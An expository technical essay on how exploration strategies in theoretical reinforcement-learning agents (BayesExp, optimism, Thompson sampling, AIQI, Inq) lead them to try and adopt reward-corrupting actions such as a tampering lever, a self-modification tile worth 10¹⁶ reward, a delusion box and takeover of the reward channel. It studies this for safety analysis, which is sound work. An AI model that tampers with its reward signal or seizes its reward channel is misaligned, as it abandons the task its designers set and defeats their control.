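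The entropy seekers also collected more reward in the known maze than a Bayesian agent that was trying to maximise reward. They could do this because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward. But a reward maximiser with the same beliefs should do at least as well. *AIXIjs* considers a bug and a quirk of the planner as explanations, but finds both implausible and offers no other. While the result remains unexplained, it would be risky to conclude from it that seeking entropy is a good way to earn reward.

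Bonuses for prediction error in deep reinforcement learning have a similar weakness, known as the noisy TV problem.

### Failing to learn without a noise source

An entropy seeker can also go wrong when there is no random display to watch. Leike gives an example, which also appears in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, with two actions, α and β. Only α can show the agent which environment it is in. An entropy seeker values α at about 0.432 and β at 0.5, so it takes β and learns nothing.

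The example depends on environments that may return no percept at all, so the probabilities of the percepts add up to less than 1. Such environments are called semimeasures. They arise naturally in Solomonoff induction because some programs stop producing output.

The following probabilities reproduce Leike's values. There are two equally likely environments. Action α returns a percept with a probability of only 0.1, and this percept is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β returns the percept 0 with a probability of 0.5 in both. The mixture gives each of the two percepts after α a probability of 0.05, and the entropy formula yields

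2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 0.432.

For β, the formula gives 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) = 0.5. An information seeker would choose α over β, because α has a 10 per cent chance of providing 1 bit of information and β can provide none.

This failure is narrower than the attraction to noise, and we can fix it by rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. α is then worth 1 bit to the entropy seeker and β is worth nothing. Rescaling doesn't help with a detuned television, because its probabilities already add up to 1.

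### A permanent choice between an answer and a display

In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, introduced in the first section, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its random display, whereas an agent that watches noise in a maze can leave later.

Each observation is one of four, numbered 0 to 3, and combines a digit and a colour. An agent that inspects learns from the first digit whether the alarm will ever ring, while an agent that plays gets a random first observation. After that, display steps and alarm steps alternate. On a display step, an agent that chose to play sets the digit by pressing one of two buttons, and the machine picks the colour at random. An agent that inspected sees a 0. On an alarm step, both agents observe whether the alarm is ringing. The prior probability that it never rings is 1/2. The probability that it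 rings on the first alarm step is 1/4, on the second 1/8, and so on.

The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise whether the agent inspects or plays. The active display then provides 1 bit on every later display step. An agent that inspected gets further surprise only from the alarm, with an expected half a bit on the first alarm step, a quarter on the second, and so on. Each of these alarm steps comes after a display step that is worth more, so Shannon-KSA plays at every discount factor. Square-KSA, which scores a display step at −0.5 if the display is active and −1 if it is dark, also plays at every discount factor.

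With a discount factor of 0.99, the definitions in the preprint give these totals in bits:

| Objective | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted surprise | 2.96 | 53.7 |
| Discounted information gain | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Undiscounted information gain | 2 | 2 |

Information gain favours inspection only narrowly, because an agent that plays also learns about the alarm. The longer the alarm stays silent, the more confident the agent becomes that it will never ring. An agent that inspects gets the first bit of information at the first step, and discounting gives earlier information more weight. Without discounting, inspecting and playing yield the same total information gain, which equals the entropy of the prior.

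The count-based agent receives a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times it has already seen the observation. After inspecting, the agent almost always sees a zero, and its total bonus over H steps grows roughly as 2√H. If it instead plays and always presses the button for the higher digit, it sees a zero about half the time and each of two other observations about a quarter of the time. Spreading the counts increases the total by about 70 per cent over a long horizon, which is why the agent skips inspection at horizons of 64 steps or more. If the bonus is summed over an infinite horizon, every policy has an infinite total and the agent no longer prefers playing to inspecting.

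Viteri and colleagues judge whether one policy explores better than another by whether the history it collects could be used to simulate the other's. An agent that inspected can produce a history just like one from playing. It knows the display's probabilities, so it can simulate the display by tossing its own coins, and it can copy the alarm signals from its own history. An agent that played can't simulate a history from inspecting, because the alarm might still ring later however long it has been silent, and no method of guessing the inspection result can keep the error below one half in every possible world.

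This test suggests a link with the delusion box. The display offers only observations that the agent could have generated itself, so choosing it resembles choosing self-made stimulation over evidence. This is an interpretation that Viteri and colleagues do not make. Their display is an ordinary part of the machine, and the agent does not tamper with its senses or its reward. The comparison still fits another of their results, which is that an agent rewarded for empowerment (the influence of its actions on its future observations) also prefers to play, because the buttons change the digit on an active display but have no effect on a dark one.

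The results describe policies that maximise each objective exactly, so they don't show how a learning algorithm would behave before it reaches such a policy. According to the preprint, AI assistants contributed throughout the work, including to the proofs, but a reader can check the main comparisons in the alarm environment by hand. The tie under undiscounted information gain depends on the infinitely many possible ringing times. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always gives the better-exploring policy a higher score when the set of possible worlds is finite and each world has a positive prior probability.

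### Less evidence in more stages

An agent that ignores known noise may still not seek as much evidence as possible. If it is rewarded for changes in its beliefs, it could prefer to learn less, depending on how it measures those changes. Viteri and colleagues show this with sixteen equally likely worlds, which differ in four binary digits. The agent can choose to see all four digits at once, or to see three of them one at a time and never see the fourth.

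They compare four measures of the change in the agent's weights. The first is information gain. The Brier reward squares the change in each weight and adds up the results, while the absolute reward adds up the sizes of the changes. The Hellinger reward takes the square root of every weight before and after, squares the differences and adds them up. The last two come from Orseau et al. Without discounting, the totals are:

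| Reward | Four digits at once | Three digits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

The problem is clearest with the absolute reward, which can be larger for less evidence if that evidence arrives in steps. When all four digits arrive together, the weight of the true world rises by 15/16, from 1/16 to 1, and the other worlds lose 15/16 between them, so the reward is 1.875. When a single digit arrives, half the worlds lose their combined weight of 1/2 and the other half gain it, so the reward is 1. Three digits received one at a time therefore give a total reward of 3, even though they leave two worlds possible. Information gain avoids this because the gains from successive steps add up, on average, to the gain from receiving the same evidence at once.

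An agent with the Hellinger or absolute reward prefers the three digits for every discount factor from 0.9 up to 1. But it gets no reward from known noise, which changes no weights, and it prefers inspection in the alarm environment, even without discounting. It would therefore have no reason to use a delusion box that displays coin flips, though it could still have a reason to use one that withholds real observations and releases them one at a time.

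## How do BayesExp, optimism and Thompson sampling lead a reward maximiser to try corrupting actions?

An information seeker tries the tampering lever T but has no reason to keep pulling it. A reward maximiser would pull T forever if it knew that T gives a reward of 1, but it may never find out. Several agents combine reward seeking with enough exploration to guarantee good results in the long run, and they differ in how soon exploring leads them to try T.

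### The agent that settles for good enough

A Bayesian reward maximiser values information only as a means to more reward, so it explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the optimal Bayesian policy weighs both the reward from an action and the information it provides, because the agent can use that information to get more reward later.

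For the three levers, we can scale values so that a reward of r at every step is worth r. Pulling W forever is then worth 0.6. Suppose the agent instead pulls T once and then continues with the better lever. With probability 0.1 it observes a 1 and stays with T, which is worth 1. With probability 0.9 it observes a 0 and goes back to W, which is worth 0.6γ because the first step earned nothing. The expected value is

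0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6γ = 0.1 + 0.54γ.

This exceeds 0.6 only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5/0.54, or about 0.926. At γ = 0.99, trying T is worth 0.635 and the agent tries it immediately. At γ = 0.9, trying T is worth 0.586 and the agent pulls W. Since pulling W gives it no information about T, it faces the same comparison at every later step and never finds out what T does. This protects the true reward only by accident, because the agent would also ignore a lever with the same odds that didn't corrupt its reward.

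The result depends on geometric discounting, under which the agent is equally impatient at every age. If the weight of step t is 1/t² instead, the weight falls by a smaller fraction at each step, so the agent becomes more patient and pulls T at step 26. Leike reports a theorem of Hutter's that fits this example. In environments with finitely many states where the agent can always return to where it was, the Bayesian agent approaches optimal behaviour if its effective horizon keeps growing. The effective horizon for a tolerance ε is the number of steps after which only a share ε of the total discount weight remains. At γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, it is 22 steps at every age.

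In more general environments, even a patient agent can stop exploring too soon. Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian reward maximiser is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, whatever its prior. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while the other leads through a chain of states with no reward, and this chain is longer each time the agent enters it. If the agent entered the chain infinitely often, the value of its behaviour at those moments would shrink towards zero. Its estimate of that value would shrink too, since a Bayesian agent learns the value of the policy it follows. But the agent never gives this environment less than its prior weight w, and it could get 1/2 per step there by staying out of the chain, so its estimate can't fall below w/2. The agent must therefore eventually stop entering the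 chain. A second environment can behave identically until then and afterwards make the action the agent no longer takes much better. The agent never notices, and the value of its policy stays 1/2 below the best attainable. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The prior can suppress exploration much earlier. Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy. This prior assigns a high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any departure from the policy, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects even a little reward from it. *AIXIjs* demonstrated this in a maze without traps, using an agent whose prior made traps likely on the neighbouring tiles. The agent stayed in its corner and lost 1 reward per step, because it would have lost 5 per step in a trap.

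A prior can also encourage exploration. When the agent's model gave every tile a separate chance of holding a reward dispenser, the agent sometimes found the dispenser and then left it to look for others. It explored more of the maze than an agent that knew there was only one dispenser, but earned less reward. Whether a plain Bayesian agent comes across a corrupting action therefore depends heavily on its prior.

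### A tile worth 10¹⁶

Whether the agent tries T also depends on how large the corrupted reward can be. At γ = 0.9 the agent ignores T because T can give a reward of at most 1, but it would try T if that reward could exceed 1.14. A real reward register may hold numbers far larger than any the task can produce.

*AIXIjs* includes a demonstration of this. One tile in the maze lets the agent modify its own sensors, after which every percept carries a reward equal to the largest integer that JavaScript can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent was a Bayesian reward maximiser with no exploration bonus, and it planned six steps ahead. It began by searching for the dispenser, but once the self-modification tile came within six steps, it abandoned the search and went straight to the tile. After that it had no incentive to do anything useful, since every action gave the maximum reward.

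The demonstration is evidence about whether an agent will adopt a corrupting action it already considers possible, not whether it will discover one. The agent headed for the tile before ever visiting it, so its model must already have given the tile some chance of a huge reward. That chance could have been tiny. Even a one in a hundred trillion chance of a reward of 10¹⁶ gives an expected reward of 100 per step, more than the dispenser's average of 75. An agent with such a model needs no bonus to lead it to the tile. A bonus makes more difference when the corrupted reward is limited, as it is for T, or when the agent doesn't expect the action to increase its reward.

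### BayesExp on the three levers

Bayesian agents explore too little in general environments, while information seekers explore enough but ignore the reward. Leike explains why seeking information until a fixed time and then switching to reward doesn't work. The agent should switch once its policy is close to optimal, but it can't check this without knowing the true environment.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, decides again and again instead. It keeps track of two values, the most reward it can expect and the most information it can expect to gain, and never adds them together. It also has a threshold ε_t, which shrinks towards zero as the step number t grows. The agent repeats this procedure:

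1. Work out the effective horizon H for the tolerance ε_t.
2. Work out how much information the best information-seeking policy would gain over the next H steps.
3. If this is more than ε_t, follow that policy for H steps.
4. Otherwise, take one step of the reward-maximising policy.

The agent commits to H steps because some discoveries take a sequence of actions. For example, a robot that must climb onto a table to reach its reward sensor would learn nothing about the sensor from a single exploratory step.

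Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the threshold is 1/√t bits. The first pull of T has an expected information gain of 0.469 bits, and the other levers have none. The threshold falls from 1 at the first step to 0.5 at the fourth, so the agent pulls W for the first four steps. At step 5 the threshold falls to 0.447, below the expected gain from T. The effective horizon for a tolerance of 0.447 is 8 steps, so the agent seeks information from step 5 to step 12.

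It has to pull T at least once in this phase. The other seven steps offer no information, and the information-seeking policy is indifferent about how to spend them. The phase therefore costs between 0.6 and 4.8 of true reward, depending on how the agent breaks ties. (If the agent used natural logarithms, the information on offer would be 0.325 nats and a threshold of 1/√t nats would fall below it at step 10. The choice of unit affects when the phase starts but not whether it does.)

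After step 12 the agent has nothing left to learn and maximises reward from then on. If T paid 0, the agent goes back to W. If T paid 1, the agent pulls T forever and its true reward is zero. Averaged over the two cases, its observed reward per step rises from 0.6 to 0.64, while its true reward falls from 0.6 to 0.54.

The information bonus leads the agent to discover T's reward, and reward maximisation then keeps it pulling T. Without the bonus, this agent would have pulled W forever. Removing the bonus after step 12 would not stop it from pulling T, because by then the agent no longer acts on the bonus.

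An agent that used surprise instead of information gain in step 3 would never return to reward seeking, because the surprise from the noise lever N would always exceed the threshold.

### What BayesExp guarantees

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the true environment is among the agent's candidates and the prior has finite entropy. This means that the gap between the best attainable value and the value of the agent's policy, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero with probability 1.

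*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives the intuition. An agent whose prior has finite entropy eventually has little left to learn, so it explores less often. Whenever it is not exploring, it has approximately accurate beliefs about the effects of all its possible action sequences, including those it isn't taking.

The remaining condition in the theorem concerns how fast the threshold shrinks, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Each phase up to step t began with an expected gain of more than ε_t, because earlier thresholds were higher. The expected gains can't add up to more than the entropy of the prior, so the expected number of phases is at most

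(entropy of the prior) / ε_t.

Each phase lasts at most the current effective horizon H, so the expected number of exploratory steps is at most H/ε_t times the entropy. The theorem requires H/ε_t to grow more slowly than t, which makes the share of time spent exploring go to zero. Under geometric discounting, a threshold of ε_t = 1/√t meets this condition, but 1/t shrinks too fast.

Exploration can take a long time to become rare. For a prior with an entropy of 10 bits, a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 1/√t bits, the agent itself would expect to explore for at most 66 per cent of the first million steps, about 9 per cent of the first hundred million and about 1 per cent of the first ten billion. It may explore much less than these upper limits, as it does with the three levers.

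Weak optimality averages the gap from the optimal value over time, because a single exploration phase can still lose a lot of value, however late it comes. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to go to zero with probability 1. Leike reports that Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy achieves this in all computable environments. If the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, a deterministic policy can't even be weakly optimal, because a single exploration phase then takes up too large a share of the agent's life.

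A later agent, Inq, avoids this barrier by exploring at random. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes Inq as similar to BayesExp, except that its probability of exploring depends on how much information it expects to gain by exploring for various lengths of time. That probability also goes to zero as the information runs out.

All these guarantees concern observed reward. If T works, the best attainable value is 1, and an agent that keeps pulling W falls short of it by 0.4 at every step. Even a weakly optimal agent must pull T almost all the time in the long run, so adopting T counts as success under the theorem.

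### Optimism

In papers from 2012 to 2015, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter developed optimism, a simpler way to explore. An optimistic agent keeps a set of environments that its observations have not yet refuted. It picks the one in which the best policy would earn the most reward and follows that policy. If the results contradict the chosen environment, the agent discards it and moves to the next most favourable one.

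With the three levers, the agent considers two environments. The best policy is worth 1 if T tampers with the register and 0.6 if it doesn't, so the agent acts as if T tampers and pulls it at the first step. It does this whatever its discount factor, and even if the probability of tampering is one in a billion, as long as the possibility is in the set. If a 1 appears, the agent has no reason to explore further.

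This makes optimism the most direct route to a corrupting action. A broken or hijacked reward channel can show the highest possible reward, so an environment with such a channel always ranks among the most favourable, while the most that honest work can earn is often lower. An agent that has seen nothing to rule out tampering will therefore tend to try it before settling for an ordinary reward.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* states that optimism gives weak asymptotic optimality, but only in a restricted set of environments. The noise lever can illustrate what goes wrong without that restriction. Suppose that, for every number k, an optimistic agent also considers an environment in which N starts to give a reward of 1 at the k-th pull. Each pull that doesn't give this reward rules out one of these environments but leaves another in which the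 next pull will. If T turned out to give no reward, the agent could pull N forever. A Bayesian agent would eventually stop, because the remaining environments would become too improbable to justify another pull.

Bandit algorithms use a milder form of optimism, which *AIXIjs* describes because its planner relies on it. The rule, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", chooses the action a with the highest

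R̂(a) + C √(log t / N(a)),

where R̂(a) is the average reward from a so far, N(a) is how often the agent has taken it, t is the total number of steps and C sets the size of the bonus. The logarithm keeps growing, so the agent returns to every action infinitely often. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, it would pull T about 23 times in the first 10,000 steps if T always paid 0. One pull would be enough for an agent that knew T's reward never changes, but UCB doesn't use that knowledge. If T paid 1, its average would be the highest of the three and the agent would pull it almost all the time.

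### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling plans for a random environment instead of the most favourable one. The method goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on what are now called bandits. In the version Leike studies, the agent draws an environment using the probabilities it currently assigns and follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon. It updates its beliefs as it goes, then draws again.

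In the three-lever example, the agent draws the tampering environment with probability 0.1, in which case it pulls T and learns which environment it is in. Otherwise it draws the other environment and pulls W, which leaves its beliefs unchanged. The chance that it has tried T is 65 per cent after 10 draws and 99 per cent after 44. It eventually tries T with probability 1, even at a discount factor of 0.9, where a plain Bayesian agent never does.

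Committing to a policy for a whole horizon can lose the agent a lot of true reward. At a tolerance of 0.1, the agent follows each policy for 22 steps. If it draws the tampering environment and its first pull of T gives a reward of 0, it still pulls T for the other 21 steps, because T always gives 1 in the environment it drew. It loses 13.2 of true reward, compared with 0.6 for a single pull. In an earlier version by Ortega and Braun, the agent draws a new environment at every step and would stop pulling T after one pull.

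The maze experiments in *AIXIjs* had the same problem. The agent would assume that the dispenser was on a certain tile, go there and wait until its next draw, which came 10 to 15 steps after the last. Four steps without a reward would have made it more than 99 per cent sure that the tile was empty. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the dispenser before step 50, and it did much worse than the plain Bayesian agent. Part of the reason was that some tiles were beyond the planner's reach. Drawing more often would have wasted less time on empty tiles but made distant ones even harder to reach.

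Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. The expected gap between the best attainable value and the value of the agent's policy goes to zero in every environment of a countable class, if the prior gives each environment a positive probability. The result doesn't need BayesExp's conditions on the horizon, but it is weaker than strong optimality because large gaps may keep occurring in a single history as long as they become less and less likely.

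To explain why the method works, Leike sorts the candidate environments into three groups. Some have an optimal policy that also does well in the true environment. Others predict too much reward, and the agent learns this when it follows their policies and earns less than predicted. The rest predict too little. Following their policies may never reveal the error, but the agent gathers evidence against them whenever it samples a good environment and earns more than they predict. If T works, the environment in which T pays nothing belongs to this third group. The agent could pull W for a million steps without ruling that environment out, and it discovers the error only because it sometimes samples the true environment.

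Leike also connects this guarantee to regret, the total reward an agent misses compared with the best policy. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and the discount function meets some minor conditions, its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. This regret is again measured in observed reward. If T works, the agent's regret in true reward grows by 0.6 with every pull of T.

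### An agent without a model

Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that, until recently, every established optimal agent in this field kept an explicit model of its environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns directly how much reward to expect from an action. Kim and Lee introduce a model-free optimal agent called AIQI. It keeps a Bayes mixture over ways of predicting its own future reward from its history and next action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

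For any ε above zero, Kim and Lee can choose the agent's settings so that the gap to the best attainable value eventually stays within ε, with probability 1. This is stronger than BayesExp's guarantee because it doesn't average over time, but weaker because the gap need not disappear. Their guarantee requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture includes the correct predictor of the agent's rewards. Those rewards depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the mixture, so the condition is partly about the agent itself. Kim and Lee show that the agent can meet it using a reflective oracle, a theoretical device for reasoning about programs that refer to themselves. They also use their method to prove that an older agent, Self-AIXI, is ε-optimal without some of the assumptions in the original proof.

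AIQI does not calculate novelty or information, or receive a bonus for either. But if it explores at random on 3 per cent of its steps, it picks T by chance on 1 per cent of all steps. It should try T within about 100 steps on average, and then learn to prefer it if it gives a reward of 1. Designers can't stop an agent from finding T just by replacing an information bonus with random exploration.

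The agents react very differently to a less plausible corrupting action. The next table assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and compares the original lever with one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering.

| Agent | First pull of T if tampering has probability 0.1 | First pull of T if tampering has probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayesian agent | never | never |
| BayesExp, threshold 1/√t bits | in the phase that starts at step 5 | in the phase that starts at step 7,685 |
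| Optimistic agent | step 1 | step 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 10th draw on average | 1,000th draw on average |
| AIQI, 3% random exploration | about step 100 on average | about step 100 on average |

Unlike optimism and random exploration, BayesExp and Thompson sampling take longer to try an unlikely corrupting action, which gives the designers more time to find and remove it.

The agents also respond differently when the task gives more reward. If W gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.6, T could at best equal it. The plain Bayesian agent would stay with W at any discount factor below 1, and an optimistic agent or a Thompson sampler would pull T only if it broke a tie that way. BayesExp would still pull T in the phase that starts at step 5, because it compares the available information with the threshold and ignores how much reward it already gets.

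## Must an agent that learns to act optimally everywhere try every corrupting action?

In the three-lever example, BayesExp learns everything about the tampering lever T from one pull, because it considers only two hypotheses. An agent that must learn to act optimally in every computable environment can't learn this so quickly, because however often T has given a reward of 0, there is some computable environment in which the next pull gives a positive one. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter build on this observation to prove a theorem about everything such an agent could do, including destroying itself. They don't discuss reward corruption, but their theorem is general enough to cover it.

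### Optimal from the current position

The theorem applies to agents that are strongly or weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced both guarantees. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the best attainable value and the value of the agent's own policy to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap.

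Both values count only reward from the agent's current history onward. If the agent falls into a trap where every action gives a reward of 0, the gap between the two values is zero from then on, because even the best policy gets no reward there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this standard counts an agent as successful even if it has entered "Hell", a state with low reward forever.

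Regret is a stricter standard than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start. No agent can keep its regret low in every environment. Leike describes two environments in which one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, with the actions swapped between the two. Whatever the agent does first, it loses 1 per step in one of them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider their result more substantial than failures to keep regret low, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard. Leike had already argued informally that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, since any of them might lead to high reward.

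### One more try

The "Try Everything" lemma applies to any procedure that a computer program could specify, such as "pull T" or "climb onto the table and unscrew the sensor", and any situation that a program can recognise from the history. If the situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out the procedure from there infinitely often. The lemma assumes the agent can't get near-maximal reward forever.

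The levers show how the proof works. Suppose T always gives a reward of 0, and the agent pulls it five times, then returns to lever W for good, earning 0.6 per step. Now consider a second environment that is identical until the sixth pull of T, from which point every reward is 1. This environment is computable, so the guarantee covers it. The agent would see the same things there and behave the same way, so it would earn 0.6 per step when it could have earned 1. The gap would stay at 0.4 forever, which contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must pull T a sixth time. By the same argument, it must pull T a seventh time, and so on without end.

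The agent might repeatedly start a procedure with several steps without ever finishing it, so the proof adds one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step procedure infinitely often, each time it is one action away from a possible reward of 1 forever. If it always turned back, it would violate the optimality guarantee in the environment where that reward exists.

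The guarantee must hold in every environment, even if the agent considers the second one absurdly improbable. The paper mentions that one of its authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous opportunity.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

In the paper, an event is a set of complete histories, such as all those in which something destroys the agent. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation recurs forever and, every time it occurs, following a particular computable policy for k steps would cause the event with a probability of at least ε. The policy, k and ε must be the same each time, and ε must be above zero. If no situation and policy meet these conditions, the event "becomes inaccessible".

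The theorem follows from the lemma. If an event is accessible infinitely often, the agent will infinitely often carry out the policy that can cause it. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing the event, the probability that N separate attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Every event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

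Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, could not lose this ability without losing many others.

Without the fixed minimum probability ε, an agent could keep trying forever and never succeed. Suppose engineers strengthen a lock after each attempt to break it, so that the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/8, the third with 1/16 and so on. Even if the agent never stops trying, it has a 58 per cent chance of never breaking the lock. Breaking the lock counts as inaccessible in this case, although each attempt could succeed.

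For a weakly optimal agent, the theorem covers only opportunities whose share of all steps stays above some positive level. If a technician opens a hatch at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent has 20 opportunities to reach through it in the first million steps. A strongly optimal agent must use infinitely many of these opportunities, but a weakly optimal agent can ignore them all because losses at such rare steps don't affect the long-run average.

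### Taking over the reward channel

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem holds for any event, including the agent's takeover of its own reward channel, though they do not apply it to reward corruption. An agent with the strong guarantee will therefore either take over the channel at some point or eventually stop having recurring opportunities to do so.

Defining this event takes some care because the true reward never appears in the history. One solution is to define the takeover by the agent's actions, such as completing the series of commands that rewrites the reward register in this environment. For destruction, the paper suggests showing the history to a person and asking whether something seems to have destroyed the agent. The same test would work for a takeover that leaves traces in the history.

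The theorem mainly concerns discovery, and it requires more discovery than the agents in the three-lever example needed. If T always yields 0, a strongly optimal agent must still pull it infinitely often, though less and less frequently, and it loses 0.6 of true reward with each pull. If T yields 0.9, the guarantee also requires the agent to adopt it, as it does when T yields 1.

Inaccessibility means something different for a reward channel than for destruction, because an agent that can't reach its reward register may be fully capable of everything else. Its designers want this, and if they secure the channel well enough, the theorem can hold without any corruption. But the agent may also lose access by destroying itself before it corrupts its reward, and the theorem doesn't determine which happens first. The theorem also doesn't apply to opportunities that arise only finitely often, so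 the agent may never use a security hole that engineers close after a thousand steps.

### When corruption pays the maximum

The lemma relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which states that no sequence of actions has a value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so for most of its effective horizon. Without this assumption the proof fails, because an agent that already earns 1 at every step loses nothing by not trying anything else.

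A perfect delusion box violates the assumption, as does lever T if it always gives a reward of 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider a case where people decide to give an agent near-maximal reward forever and design the agent to recognise this. The agent could then stop exploring, which would more or less freeze its policy. With a delusion box, the agent could arrange the same reward for itself.

Asymptotic optimality then leads to corruption without the lemma, as it does with a lever T that gives a reward of 1. If a strongly optimal agent can enter a perfect box at any step, it must eventually either use the box or find something else that gives as much reward.

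When the box takes time to reach, exploration can lead an agent to adopt a corrupting action that an informed agent with the same discount factor would decline. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and the walk to the box takes ten steps without reward. From the workbench, going to the box is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while honest work is worth 0.6, so a reward maximiser that knew all this would stay at work. But the proof of the lemma uses the No Heaven Assumption only to keep the value of the agent's own policy below 1. An agent that stays at work meets this condition, so it must eventually make the ten-step walk. Once it is in the box, it earns 1 per step and has no reward-based reason to leave.

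Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and the agent Inq satisfy the lemma even where such a heaven exists. They give no separate proof, but the reason is fairly clear for BayesExp and Inq, which decide whether to explore based on how much information is available, not on how much reward they already get. These two agents would occasionally leave even a perfect box to try something else, which might destroy them. The additional claim matters more for Thompson sampling, because they describe it as weakly asymptotically optimal, whereas Leike proved optimality in mean and left the weak version open.

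### How Inq explores

The same three authors introduced Inq, the "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Until then, nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones.

Inq plans "expeditions" of every length. An m-step expedition is the plan that promises the most information over m steps. At each step, Inq takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

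min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G },

where G is the information gain that the agent expected when the expedition began and η is a constant. It considers expeditions that start now as well as those that could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. The upper limits 1/(m²(m + 1)) for all of these add up to 1. With whatever probability remains, Inq takes the action that maximises expected reward.

In the three-lever example, the one-step expedition is to pull T, which has an expected information gain of 0.469 bits. If η is 1 and Inq measures information in bits, Inq pulls T with a probability of at least 0.469 at every step until it has tried T. This takes about two steps on average, and Inq has a probability above 99.8 per cent of trying T within ten steps, whatever the discount factor. If T had a 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering, the expected gain would be 0.0114 bits and Inq would need at most 88 steps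 on average, far fewer than BayesExp with a threshold of 1/√t bits. A smaller η would make Inq slower, so the comparison with BayesExp depends on the settings.

Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition, whereas BayesExp commits to exploring for a whole effective horizon. The value of BayesExp's policy drops each time it does this. If Inq did the same, these drops would recur forever and it couldn't be strongly optimal. But Inq is very unlikely to finish a long expedition. It draws each action of a particular ten-step expedition with a probability of at most 1 in 1,100, so the chance of completing all ten through these draws alone is at most about 4 in 10³¹.

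Random exploration can succeed where deterministic policies fail because a randomizing agent can explore forever while its expected loss at each step shrinks to zero. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and infinitely often in total. A deterministic agent suffers the full loss whenever it explores. Inq's optimality proof also requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent must not become more and more farsighted as it ages. Geometric discounting meets this condition.

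### How long it takes and whom it binds

The theorem gives no timescale. Leike notes that asymptotic optimality places no requirement on any finite number of steps, so an agent can delay exploring for arbitrarily long. Suppose that BayesExp, with an exploration threshold of 1/√t bits at step t, assigns a corrupting action a one in a million chance of working, and that one attempt would show whether it works. The expected information gain from the attempt is about 0.00002 bits, and the threshold falls below this after roughly 2.2 billion steps. At one step per second, that is almost 70 years.

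Exploration can also cause harm much sooner if traps are common. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in a simulated maze where each tile had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three explored until they fell into traps. The experiment provides little evidence about rare traps.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The lemma may not apply to an agent that considers fewer environments, and it does not apply to BayesExp with the three levers. But the proof still works for a smaller class if, for each environment in the class, the class also contains the altered copies in which one more try leads to maximal reward forever.

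In the forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter objected that the guarantee covers universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. One of the paper's authors replied that people can only be "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection is strong against the claim that an agent must keep repeating corrupting actions forever, since the lemma derives that repetition from environments that change without warning. But it is much weaker against trying such an action once, because the agent in the three-lever example has good reason to find out what T does even though the laws of physics never change.

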